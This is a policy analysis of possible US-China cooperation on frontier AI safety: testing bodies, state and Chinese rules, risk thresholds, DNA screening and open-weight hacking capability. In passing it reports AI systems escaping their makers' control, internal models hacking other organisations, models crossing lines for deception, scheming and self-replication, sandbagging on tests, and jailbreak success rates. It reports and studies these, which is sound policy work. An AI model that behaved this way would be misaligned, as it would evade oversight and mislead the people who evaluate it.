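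According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center must concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It must also assess "adversary" models, resist foreign regulation that burdens American technology, and help ensure American dominance of international standards. These tasks would make it awkward for the center to write a common standard with Chinese testers.

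CAISSI is also small, and its leadership is unstable. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the White House pushed out its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. The next director resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since.

In June, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while the government put the executive order into effect. But NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. Either the pause started after that assessment or it did not apply to Chinese models.

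### State laws and company promises

The binding American rules written specifically for frontier models come from the states. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties, which include publishing a safety framework and following it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such frameworks. A company lists the dangerous abilities it will test for, sets a threshold for each, and commits to particular safeguards if a model crosses one. Anthropic applied AI Safety Level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 under its framework.

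California's Senate Bill 53 legally requires AI companies to follow the safety frameworks they had previously only promised to follow. The frameworks must cover cyberattacks, models that help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and models that evade their developers' control. But each company still sets its own thresholds and can change them if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is little for a company that spends billions on training a model.

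New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and is due to take effect in January 2027. Both laws rely on disclosure, and neither requires a company to get permission before releasing a model.

The federal government has been trying to limit state regulation of AI. A December 2025 executive order targeted state AI laws, but overriding them generally takes an act of Congress, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) points out. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would temporarily override some of these laws. A similar law that covered frontier models could remove the legal duty to follow a safety framework, unless it created a federal duty to replace it.

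Trump has preferred voluntary promises from AI companies. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, he asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a safety pact. According to ABC News, the administration has not said how it will check that they comply.

### China's filing system

China's main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which have been in force since August 2023 and apply to AI services for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Asia Society calls this filing system the primary way such services get clearance.

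The provider must show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is reasonably reliable. A national standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654, turns these aims into tests with numerical thresholds and covers 31 kinds of risk. The standard is formally a recommendation, but a company that needs the CAC's approval has reason to follow it.

Zhang and colleagues find that these rules mainly cover harmful content and ordinary security, and do little to prevent catastrophes. They still see the rules as a foundation, since Chinese companies are already used to testing a model against set criteria before launch. Regulators could add a test for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons without first creating a new approval system.

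### Framework 2.0 and company commitments

Chinese officials have already named those risks in guidance. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, issued on 15 September 2025, covers the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as well as loss of human control and the misuse of open-source models. China's cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, and the national computer emergency team wrote it under the CAC's guidance.

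The framework grades a risk by where people use the AI, how widely they use it and how capable it is. The grades give Chinese and American officials some common vocabulary, but the framework is not binding and does not require a company to withhold a model that reaches a given grade.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, also signed safety commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. A July 2025 update added a promise to assess the risk of misuse in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed it. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication but has not published the results, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests were demanding or whether they affected any release.

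China may soon have stronger rules. On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. These changes could make tests for dangerous abilities compulsory. China would then need a body able to run the tests, and the NDRC is not a technical agency, though it is increasingly influential on AI.

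### The Shanghai AI Lab's tests

China's most detailed thresholds come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025, sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits a model should not cross. A developer whose model nears a yellow line should add protection and oversight. If the model crosses a red line, the developer may have to halt its development or release. A model crosses one of the red lines for biology if it makes harmful biological agents easier to get and spread.

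The same month, the Shanghai lab reported that none of the 18 Chinese and American models it tested crossed a red line in any of seven areas.

| Area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Hacking | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research by AI | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | The lab could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line |
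| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models crossed the yellow line |
| Deception and scheming | Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line |
| Collusion between models | No red line crossed |

The hacking result is badly out of date. Since then, models have completed AISI's simulated attacks, including the one on the well-defended Zero Energy network. In February 2026 the Shanghai lab published a follow-up with harder hacking scenarios, but it covered five areas and left out biology and chemistry, where the first round's results were least certain.

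The lab has shown that Chinese researchers can test for many of the dangers that worry American researchers, including in American models. But the lab is not a regulator, and developers can ignore the limits it sets.

In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, reported tests of 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often "non-professionals" could use a model to produce complete attack code, which is close to what American researchers call uplift.

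### The two systems compared

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Hacking in the federal order; weapons and loss of control in state laws as well | Mostly content and individual rights in binding rules; hacking, weapons and loss of control in guidance |
| Thresholds | Secret federal threshold for hacking; companies set their own for other risks | Numerical thresholds in the filing standard; voluntary yellow and red lines for catastrophic risks |
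| Who tests | Developers, CAISSI and security agencies | Developers, with the CAC reviewing; research institutes separately |
| When | Before release, if the developer agrees | Before public launch, by law |
| Who can stop a release | The developer; the Commerce Department, through export controls | The developer; the CAC, by refusing clearance |
| Are results published? | Companies publish some; the federal hacking tests are classified | Research institutes publish some; DeepSeek has kept its own private |

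### Where could a dangerous model be stopped?

Suppose a company in California finishes a closed model that can break into a well-defended network by itself. The company's own tests should reveal this, and it could then limit the release, as Anthropic did with Mythos. If the company's published framework requires strong safeguards for such a model, releasing it without them would break California law, though the state could penalise the company only after the release.

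The company could also take the model to the federal government. The NSA's director would probably designate it as covered, and officials could spend up to 30 days testing it and then ask for a limited release, as they did with GPT-5.6. The company could avoid this by skipping the tests and launching. The Commerce Department might then impose export controls, but by that time the model would be in use, and a criminal gang could have done a lot with it.

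Suppose a company in Beijing builds the same model. Under the industry commitments, it should test for misuse, but no regulator would punish it for testing badly. To offer the model to the Chinese public, it would need clearance from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which could refuse. This is a firmer barrier than any in the United States because it applies before launch and the company can't opt out.

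But the CAC might not notice the danger. A model that handled political questions acceptably and met the standard's other requirements could get clearance without anyone measuring how well it hacks. And if the company kept the model for internal use, or offered it only abroad, the Interim Measures would not apply. They were not designed to protect an American hospital from a Chinese model. (If either company published the model's weights, neither government could recall the copies.)

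### Testers without power, and officials without testers

In both countries, the bodies that know most about testing frontier models often have no power to act on what they find. That power often belongs to bodies that lack the skill to test. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap".

CAISI is the main American example of an agency that knows the models well but can only make recommendations. The Office of the National Cyber Director has more political weight, but it mostly works on defending networks. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency and national laboratories handle nuclear risk, and have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting since April 2024. The NSA comes closest to having both skill and power, because it has technical staff and its director decides which models are covered. But an intelligence agency is a difficult choice to send to early talks with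 China.

In China, the CAC has the power, and it has direct access to the top leadership through a party commission that includes Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi. Most of the expertise in testing for catastrophic risks is at institutions like Shanghai AI Lab. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which sometimes represents the country abroad as its AI safety institute, is a network of such institutions and does not test models itself. Asia Society doubts that Chinese testers work as closely with developers as CAISI does. The Foreign Ministry, which led China's side at the 2024 Geneva talks, has neither the technical staff nor the rank to direct the other bodies.

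Many other countries are in a similar position. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that most were better prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation or compliance checks. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for controlling how developers deploy risky models.

Asia Society's description fits China better than it now fits the United States. Asia Society wrote it before the US government finished its secret testing rules, and the Fable case shows that the government can stop a model when it wants to. But the United States lacks a public rule that connects test results to decisions, so developers and Chinese negotiators can't predict which result would lead to a suspension.

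Since October the administration has been moving its AI testers closer to senior officials. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) describes a new group under the director of national intelligence that includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the AI talks with China. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relays a report that three senior CAISSI officials will move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

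The move could help CAISSI's findings reach the people who decide on releases, but it could also make the findings less independent. According to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News, some critics worry that officials might alter or mute them to suit the technology industry. The centre would also be less useful in talks with China if Beijing came to see its results as political.

CAISI is a US government agency with no exact Chinese equivalent, so Beijing would still have to decide whom to send to meet the American testers. Asia Society thinks regular talks could push China to concentrate its testing in a few institutes and give them more authority. It suggests watching whether the Chinese delegation includes Zeng Yi, head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, as a sign of how seriously Beijing takes the technical side.

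## What would a shared standard contain?

Trump and Xi did not define the "minimum guardrails" that Trump mentioned after Shenzhen, and neither government has published a draft standard. But experts in both countries mostly propose setting common limits on what models will help people do, testing models before release, sharing information about malicious users, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. DNA screening would probably do the most against a biological attack, and it requires little trust. Common limits on models matter more for cyberattacks but are easier to get around.

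### Limits on what models will help with

In the Brookings essays, Kyle Chan proposes common "output guardrails" for cyber, chemical and biological uses. Each government would require its developers to make their models refuse the same kinds of requests, so if an American model refused a criminal's request, a Chinese one would too.

The two countries' models have differed widely in how well they resist misuse. In their Foreign Affairs essay *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) cite US government tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Standard jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) drew harmful responses 94% of the time, against 8% for comparable American models. The tested models are now old, and the US government has an interest in finding fault with Chinese ones, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

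For cyberattacks, Xiao suggests voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable activities and an agreed set of protected infrastructure. A developer could make its models refuse requests that violate these terms, such as requests for help tampering with a water plant's controls. The terms would be much harder to agree on if they also bound the two governments' own hackers, some of whom have broken into infrastructure to prepare for sabotage.

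The two governments could agree on common limits without revealing much. Knight and Singer would confine the talks to tools outside the model, such as content filters and restrictions on what an agent may do, because discussing a model's inner workings could give away commercial secrets. The governments would also have to keep the biological part of the standard general, because a complete list of forbidden questions would reveal which knowledge matters most.

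The limits would probably work better for biology than for hacking. Few people have a good reason to ask how to make a virus more contagious, but security testers ask for attack code every day, and an attacker can pretend to be one. Knight and Singer complain that current safeguards fail to stop determined attackers and block legitimate researchers. A workable cyber rule would therefore need a way to verify users, so that a developer could help a hospital's security team and refuse someone it can't identify.

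Developers can also remove dangerous material before training. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a list of research priorities, includes shared filters for weapons-related training data. Contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, Huawei and Shanghai AI Lab, so the idea has technical support in both countries, but the list does not commit any company to using a filter.

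### How a threshold works

Governments have little reason to put strict limits on a weak model. A threshold separates the models that need extra safeguards from those that don't. To set one, negotiators have to define a capability, choose a test that measures it, and decide which safeguard a given result triggers.

Suppose the two countries are worried about models that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The test could be ten runs on a simulated network like AISI's Zero Energy. If a model succeeded in five or more, its developer would have to check customers' identities before offering them the model.

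Companies already have thresholds of this kind but define them differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording used by three American developers. OpenAI's "High" threshold for hacking depends on what the model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's depends on the result, "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic put off setting a cyber threshold, then dropped the category in February 2026, though it still tests for hacking ability.

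One model can therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks in a year by the chance that each succeeds and the damage from each success. To use invented numbers, suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success does $1 million in damage. The expected harm is $100 million. If a public model doubled both the number of attempts and the success rate, the expected harm would rise to $400 million, an increase of $300 million. If the developer gave access only to vetted customers, and this cut the extra harm by 90%, the model would add $30 million. The model's abilities would be the same in both cases, so it would cross a capability threshold either way, but only the public release would cross a harm threshold of $100 million.

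A harm threshold is closer to what governments care about but harder to apply, because somebody has to estimate all those quantities. Anterola and colleagues describe their cyber values as illustrative. One of their benchmarks comes from California and New York, whose laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. China would have to accept that figure or propose another.

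For biology, they found too little evidence to support any number. A biological threshold would therefore have to be more cautious. For example, it could require safeguards once a developer can no longer rule out substantial help from its model, which is the basis on which Anthropic applied them to Claude Opus 4.

### Why two laboratories can disagree about one model

Chance is one reason two laboratories might reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Suppose the model's true success rate on the simulated network is 45%, and the threshold is five successes in ten runs. If each laboratory made ten runs, they would disagree about half the time. With a hundred runs each and a threshold of fifty, they would still disagree about 30% of the time. More runs would reduce the disagreement further, but they take more time and money.

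The set-up matters at least as much. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success on Zero Energy took more than five hours, so a laboratory that stopped every run at five hours would have recorded no successes. AISI also switched off the model's safeguards. A laboratory that tested the public version might have seen mostly refusals and concluded that the model itself was safe, when it had measured the safeguards instead.

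The model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues call for tests that still work when a model hides what it can do ("sandbagging"). At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said American and Chinese experts could usefully compare notes on this subject, China Daily reports.

To share a threshold, the two sides would therefore have to agree on a definition and on the test conditions: the number of runs, the time limit, the tools the model gets, whether its safeguards are on, and (for uplift) what the comparison group may use. Otherwise, a company could look for whichever accredited laboratory gave its model the lowest score.

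### When sharing a test spreads knowledge

Sharing a test for dangerous capabilities can backfire, even though it is the obvious way to get matching results. A good biology test contains questions that experts find hard, along with the correct answers, so it is also a good study guide. Even without the answers, the choice of questions shows which steps the experts think hold attackers back.

A simulated network does not contain secrets of that kind, but a developer can train on it. If the software scores each attempt automatically, the developer can let a model try thousands of times and reinforce whatever works. The model gets better at hacking, and the network becomes useless as a test because the model has practised on it.

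Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, warns that learning how to test for a capability is sometimes close to learning how to build it. Sheehan would judge each exchange by weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. For example, if a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to have it. Bucknall and colleagues add that tests for chemical, biological and nuclear abilities can expose national security information, but they think shared protocols are among the more suitable areas for rivals to cooperate on.

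### Shared methods, private results

The United States and China can get most of the benefit of a common test without sharing its contents. Knight and Singer suggest that the two countries discuss how to run tests but withhold the tactics that make a model misbehave. For biology, the countries would also discuss trials like Active Site's, in which participants use AI to attempt harmless experiments that stand in for dangerous ones.

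The two governments could agree on a written method that specifies the capability to be tested, the number of runs and the other test conditions. Each would then write its own secret questions, test its own country's models and keep the scores to itself. To check that their methods matched, both could first test one older, freely available model on harmless tasks and compare the results openly. If one side's laboratory scored the model at 20% and the other's at 60%, they would know they had a problem before relying on the method for anything important.

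Neither side would learn the other's questions or how close the other's newest models were to the threshold. Zhang and colleagues note that the commitments many Chinese companies signed in 2024 include "red teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), so Chinese companies would not have to start from nothing.

Private results leave each side relying on the other's honesty. In a September commentary, China's state broadcaster demanded that the United States first investigate its own companies and subject them to third-party audits, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Outside audits in each country would partly solve this problem, and an Illinois law will require them for frontier models from January 2028.

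Joint testing would give better information. The British and American institutes have tested models together, but their countries are allies. Letting Chinese officials examine an unreleased American model, or American officials a Chinese one, would expose what each side most wants to protect.

Testing lets a developer learn what a model can do before criminals have it, while the developer can still limit the release, but a test does not stop an attack by itself.

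### Information about malicious users

Suppose Anthropic bans a gang that has been using Claude to write ransomware, and the gang moves to a Chinese company's service. If Anthropic shares the pattern of the gang's requests, the Chinese company might recognise the gang in days instead of months. Chan's version of this exchange would cover the activity, examples of prompts and outputs, the likely aim and, where possible, who was responsible.

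It would hinder organised groups that keep coming back more than a lone attacker who has never been caught. It would also do little about people who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

Sharing reports on banned users would reveal more than the other proposals. A report can show how the company spots misuse, and may contain a customer's private data or information from a spy agency. It may also include a prompt that got past one model's safeguards and could work on others. The banned user may even be working for the government that receives the report.

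*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes standard procedures for sharing information, conducting joint investigations and collecting evidence across borders. It cites the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime as a precedent, but China has not joined it. Police cooperation between the two countries has also been easy to interrupt. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls in the newsletter ChinaTalk that China suspended a series of law enforcement talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in 2022.

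A lighter version might survive better. Before the September talks, the United States suggested that AI companies in both countries should "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report cited by the Center for American Progress. Companies could exchange samples of malicious software, or descriptions of new techniques, without naming anyone. Chan now recommends "selective sharing", which could begin with incidents that are already public. This is safer, but companies learn less from incidents they already know about.

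### Screening DNA orders

A laboratory can order DNA by sending the sequence to a supplier, which makes and ships it. Under a screening rule, the supplier would first compare the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is and why they want the DNA. Michael O'Hanlon would extend the checks to people who want to use advanced synthesis equipment. Otherwise an attacker with access to a machine could avoid the suppliers.

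Each government would apply the rule to its own suppliers. The two governments would have to agree on which categories of sequence to check, but each could keep its own detailed database and test its suppliers by sending them fake orders. None of this would reveal information about either country's AI models. The sensitive information is the database, which could guide an attacker, and the unpublished research of honest customers.

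Screening makes it harder to get materials, the step where a chatbot's advice helps least. In the earlier five-step example, AI raised a beginner's overall chance of success from 0.24% to 2.2%. If screening cut the chance of getting the materials from 30% to 3%, the overall chance would fall to 0.22%, slightly below the 0.24% without AI.

That assumes the attacker can't find a supplier who doesn't screen. An agreement between two countries wouldn't cover suppliers elsewhere, which is why Bengio and colleagues want screening to be global. The agreement also wouldn't address chemical weapons or the theft of pathogens from laboratories. Singer (2026) notes that physical security at biological laboratories would also have to improve worldwide, but argues that the United States and China need to lay the foundation.

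### How ambitious should the talks be?

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the two countries to use the talks to exchange best practices rather than bargain over safeguards. Technical experts would meet regularly to compare how they assess and reduce a short list of risks: cyberattacks, help with weapons, and errors by AI systems that could damage infrastructure. Red lines and limits on releasing models could come later, once the two sides had rebuilt some trust.

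Some supporters of a shared standard cite the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as a precedent. They think each president already wanted humans to keep control, so the two governments negotiated only when and how to announce it. Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" also relies on each government wanting safeguards for its own reasons. Sheehan would walk away if Chinese officials offered safety measures only in exchange for chips, because a government that adopts a safeguard as a concession is unlikely to keep improving it.

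Exchanging methods works well when each country would benefit from a safeguard anyway but doesn't know how to build it, or doubts that the other is serious. It works less well when companies that adopt a safeguard would lose customers to foreign rivals that don't. Each government then needs some assurance that the other country's companies will adopt it too, and exchanging methods does not provide that.

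Others therefore want commitments. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for agreements that would constrain China's AI development somewhat and America's modestly. They also report that Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wants red lines in areas including cyber operations, biosecurity and use by non-state actors. It would be hard to persuade Beijing to accept McGuire's terms. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, favours exchanging test methods but says China would not accept compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US".

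Qi Haotian's proposal falls between an exchange and a treaty. Qi would divide cooperation into small modules that can succeed or fail separately: the same baseline guardrails on chemical and biological outputs in both countries, limited exchanges among regulators and research institutes, and joint exercises in which unofficial experts work through an imagined attack. If Washington imposed new chip controls and Beijing cancelled the exchanges, the guardrails could stay in place. Knight and Singer would also start with a short list of severe dangers, but they expect more from governments and want them to establish best practices jointly. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete while following shared safety standards.

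The Center for American Progress thinks a focus on misuse is too narrow. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations. The Center wanted officials to discuss loss of control in September, including ways to slow AI development if it became too dangerous. It proposed that the two countries define a "genuine security threat", set up a working group, and agree that companies should publish their research on keeping models under control. It also wanted an "AI red phone" and a joint presidential statement. The governments agreed to an incident channel, but their public statements do not mention slowing AI development. Bessent had already ruled out a pause, arguing that China wouldn't pause either.

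*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further, proposing that the United States and China tell each other in advance about training runs above an agreed size, as a step towards a formal international agreement.

The Center is right that loss of control could be at least as dangerous as misuse, and the two share some technical problems. Test environments that a model can't escape are useful for both, as are tests that catch a model hiding its abilities. Experts could work on these now. But DNA screening and limits on the biological help models give shouldn't have to wait for an agreement on the speed of AI development, since neither government has shown much interest in one.

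### What do experienced negotiators think is feasible?

Kimmel asked two groups of experts to rate twelve possible topics for the official talks. One group was seven former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other was six people who work on AI safety or take part in Track II talks. Each expert rated every topic from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress) and for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

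Four topics did best on the two measures combined:

- the risk that current or near-future models help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- nuclear risk

The former officials were much more pessimistic than the other group. They gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The second is attractive because companies in both countries rely on much of the same software, so a repair protects both. But Kimmel warns that it would take close cooperation, and hospitals that patch slowly would gain less than large companies.

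The survey is small, and Kimmel recruited participants through professional contacts and referrals. In a group of seven, changing one person's rating by two points moves the average by almost 0.3, so small differences in rank mean little. All the officials were American. Still, the gap between the groups deserves attention, because the pessimists are the ones who have watched official talks with China fail. Three of the four leading topics also overlap heavily, which supports starting with biological and other weapons more strongly than the exact order does.

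### Which proposals need trust?

The table gives a rough judgement of each proposal, assuming that both governments adopt it.

| Proposal | Trust needed | Likely effect on non-state attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on biological and chemical help | Low | Moderate; mainly hinders beginners |
| Limits on help with hacking | Low to moderate | Potentially large, but easy to evade |
| Tests with shared methods and private results | Low | Indirect; shows which models need safeguards |
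| Joint tests of unreleased models | High | Indirect; gives more reliable results |
| Sharing information about malicious users | High if it names people, lower if it covers only methods | Moderate against organised groups |
| DNA screening | Low | Large against attacks that need synthetic DNA |

DNA screening offers the most benefit for its difficulty. Each country can begin alone, and the rule costs AI companies nothing. Screening still works when an attacker uses a model without safeguards. A sensible early package would combine it with parallel limits on the biological help that models give and a common method for testing models. Naming suspects would wait until the two governments had exchanged less sensitive information for a while.

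That package would do less to prevent cyberattacks, which are the more common problem today. A hacker needs only a computer and a capable model, so there is no supplier of materials who could stop them. Preventing cyberattacks therefore depends more on limits on models, which will achieve little if the attacker can download an equally good model and remove its safeguards.

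## Can an agreement between two governments cover models that anyone can download?

An agreement between the United States and China could cover a developer's decision to publish a model's weights, but not the copies people make afterwards. The two governments would have to act before release, for example by asking developers to wait or to leave dangerous material out of the training data. A general ban on publishing weights is unlikely because both countries have encouraged open models, and it would not bind developers in other countries.

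### What developers lose when they publish the weights

The developer of a closed model can suspend a gang's account, fix a safeguard that failed or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that these options depend on controlling access, so developers lose them permanently when they publish the weights.

A downloaded model still has its trained refusals, but AISI says that people with the weights can often undo them easily, and with some models they may not need to. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety nonprofit SaferAI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given. The common limits on outputs that Kyle Chan proposes would therefore mostly restrain people who use models through a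 company's service.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, has about three trillion parameters. Even compressed to four bits each, the parameters take up 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, so most users have to rent access from a company. The two governments could require those companies to check their customers and watch for misuse. This would not stop a group with enough money for its own hardware, and it will help less as smaller models become more capable.

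### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best open models trail the best closed ones, so governments get some warning of what attackers will soon be able to download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days by taking an open model's score on an index of general ability and finding when a public closed model first reached it. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

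Kimi's gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The gap grows daily until somebody releases a better open model, so its size depends on the date of measurement. Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average gap of four months since January 2026.

Open models are further behind at hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, found a gap of six to seven months between closed models and GLM-5.3, then the best open model for hacking. In July, AISI had estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

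| Estimate | What it measures | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January | General ability of the best open models | Four months |
| Barry, October | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | Six to seven months |
| AISI, July | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Four to seven months |

AISI has since tested K3.1 Pro, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, which had stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, about five months before K3.1 Pro's weights came out.

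The gap has stayed roughly the same, while the models people can download have become much better at hacking. The most serious result in NIST's test of the previous version, Kimi K3, was for a model to run code of its own choosing on a target. Kimi K3 never did this in 41 attempts, while the most capable models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average.

All these estimates compare public models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. That could give defenders extra time, but only if the companies tell them about those results.

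### What can defenders do in six months?

Suppose a closed model can break into well-defended networks on 1 January, and an equally capable open model appears six and a half months later, in mid-July. The developer takes a month to give its model to trusted partners, who start using it to look for software flaws in February. Each flaw takes a month to fix, and a slow hospital takes another 45 days to install the patch. To protect that hospital by mid-July, the partners have to find the flaw by the end of April, which gives them three months to search.

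If the open model appeared after four months instead, defenders would have only two weeks. Only the lags in this example come from real estimates, but the other delays don't shrink just because open models catch up faster, so a modest reduction in the lag can remove most of defenders' time.

The time is also most useful to organisations that can use the closed model. By July, Project Glasswing had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, MacCarthy and Schonander report, but it included no Chinese institutions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. The public version, Fable 5, blocked sensitive cybersecurity requests. A hospital in Wuhan or Nairobi benefits when a Glasswing member repairs software the hospital uses. But if the hospital wants to search its own systems for flaws with a model this capable, it may have to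 wait for an open one, which attackers can download on the same day.

After that, each time defenders fix a flaw, they have to get the fix to users before attackers exploit it. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Jaeho Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

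Some observers think holding back closed models achieves little. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that it was no longer possible to keep powerful hacking tools away from malicious people. That is a good argument against relying on restrictions forever, but a weaker one against a restriction meant to last a few months while defenders repair their software.

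In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) revisits an earlier argument. Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April, because attacks would have sped up without becoming a different kind of threat. The evidence was that the weights of GLM-5.3, which Lambert considers about as capable as Mythos, had been public for over a month with little visible effect. "Black October", a wave of serious software flaws and reported hacks, followed. Lambert still mostly holds the earlier view but is "nervous about it".

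Lambert is right that an attacker needs more than a working exploit. The Firefox attack works only if the victim visits a web page that the attacker controls. But the comparison with April is doubtful, because by the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3, defenders had spent months using Mythos and other models to repair software. A quiet month after that doesn't show what would have happened if attackers had got the same ability before the repairs.

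### Does it help to remove dangerous training data?

Removing dangerous training data is a safeguard that can still work after a model is downloaded, because users have no filter to switch off. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Moonshot removed hacking-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training material and from the environments in which the model practises tasks, while keeping general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

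The company then tested how well different models exploited real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |

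The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which could matter in an attack that needs several exploits in a row. If an attack needed five, and each succeeded independently at the rate the model scored, the overall chance of success would fall from 61% to 35%. But the same attack would have succeeded less than 1% of the time with Kimi K3, and an attacker can often retry or pick another flaw.

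Without the removal, the new model would have scored 57 points higher than its predecessor, and the removal reduced that gain by fewer than 10 points. Most of the improvement probably came from better general coding, which Moonshot wanted to keep, though its filters may also have missed some hacking material.

The removal may still have had some value. On Moonshot's test, the released Kimi model did worse than DeepSeek's open model, so an attacker who already had DeepSeek's would have gained nothing from Kimi. Without the removal, Kimi would have done better than DeepSeek's model. The results of AISI's longer simulated attacks are less reassuring, because K3.1 Pro was the first open model to match Mythos 5 on them.

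Moonshot's aim would also let the company publish more dangerous models as its competitors improved, because the aim concerns only whether a model would advance the frontier. A shared standard would need to specify whether it limits a model's absolute ability or only the ability the model adds beyond those already available.

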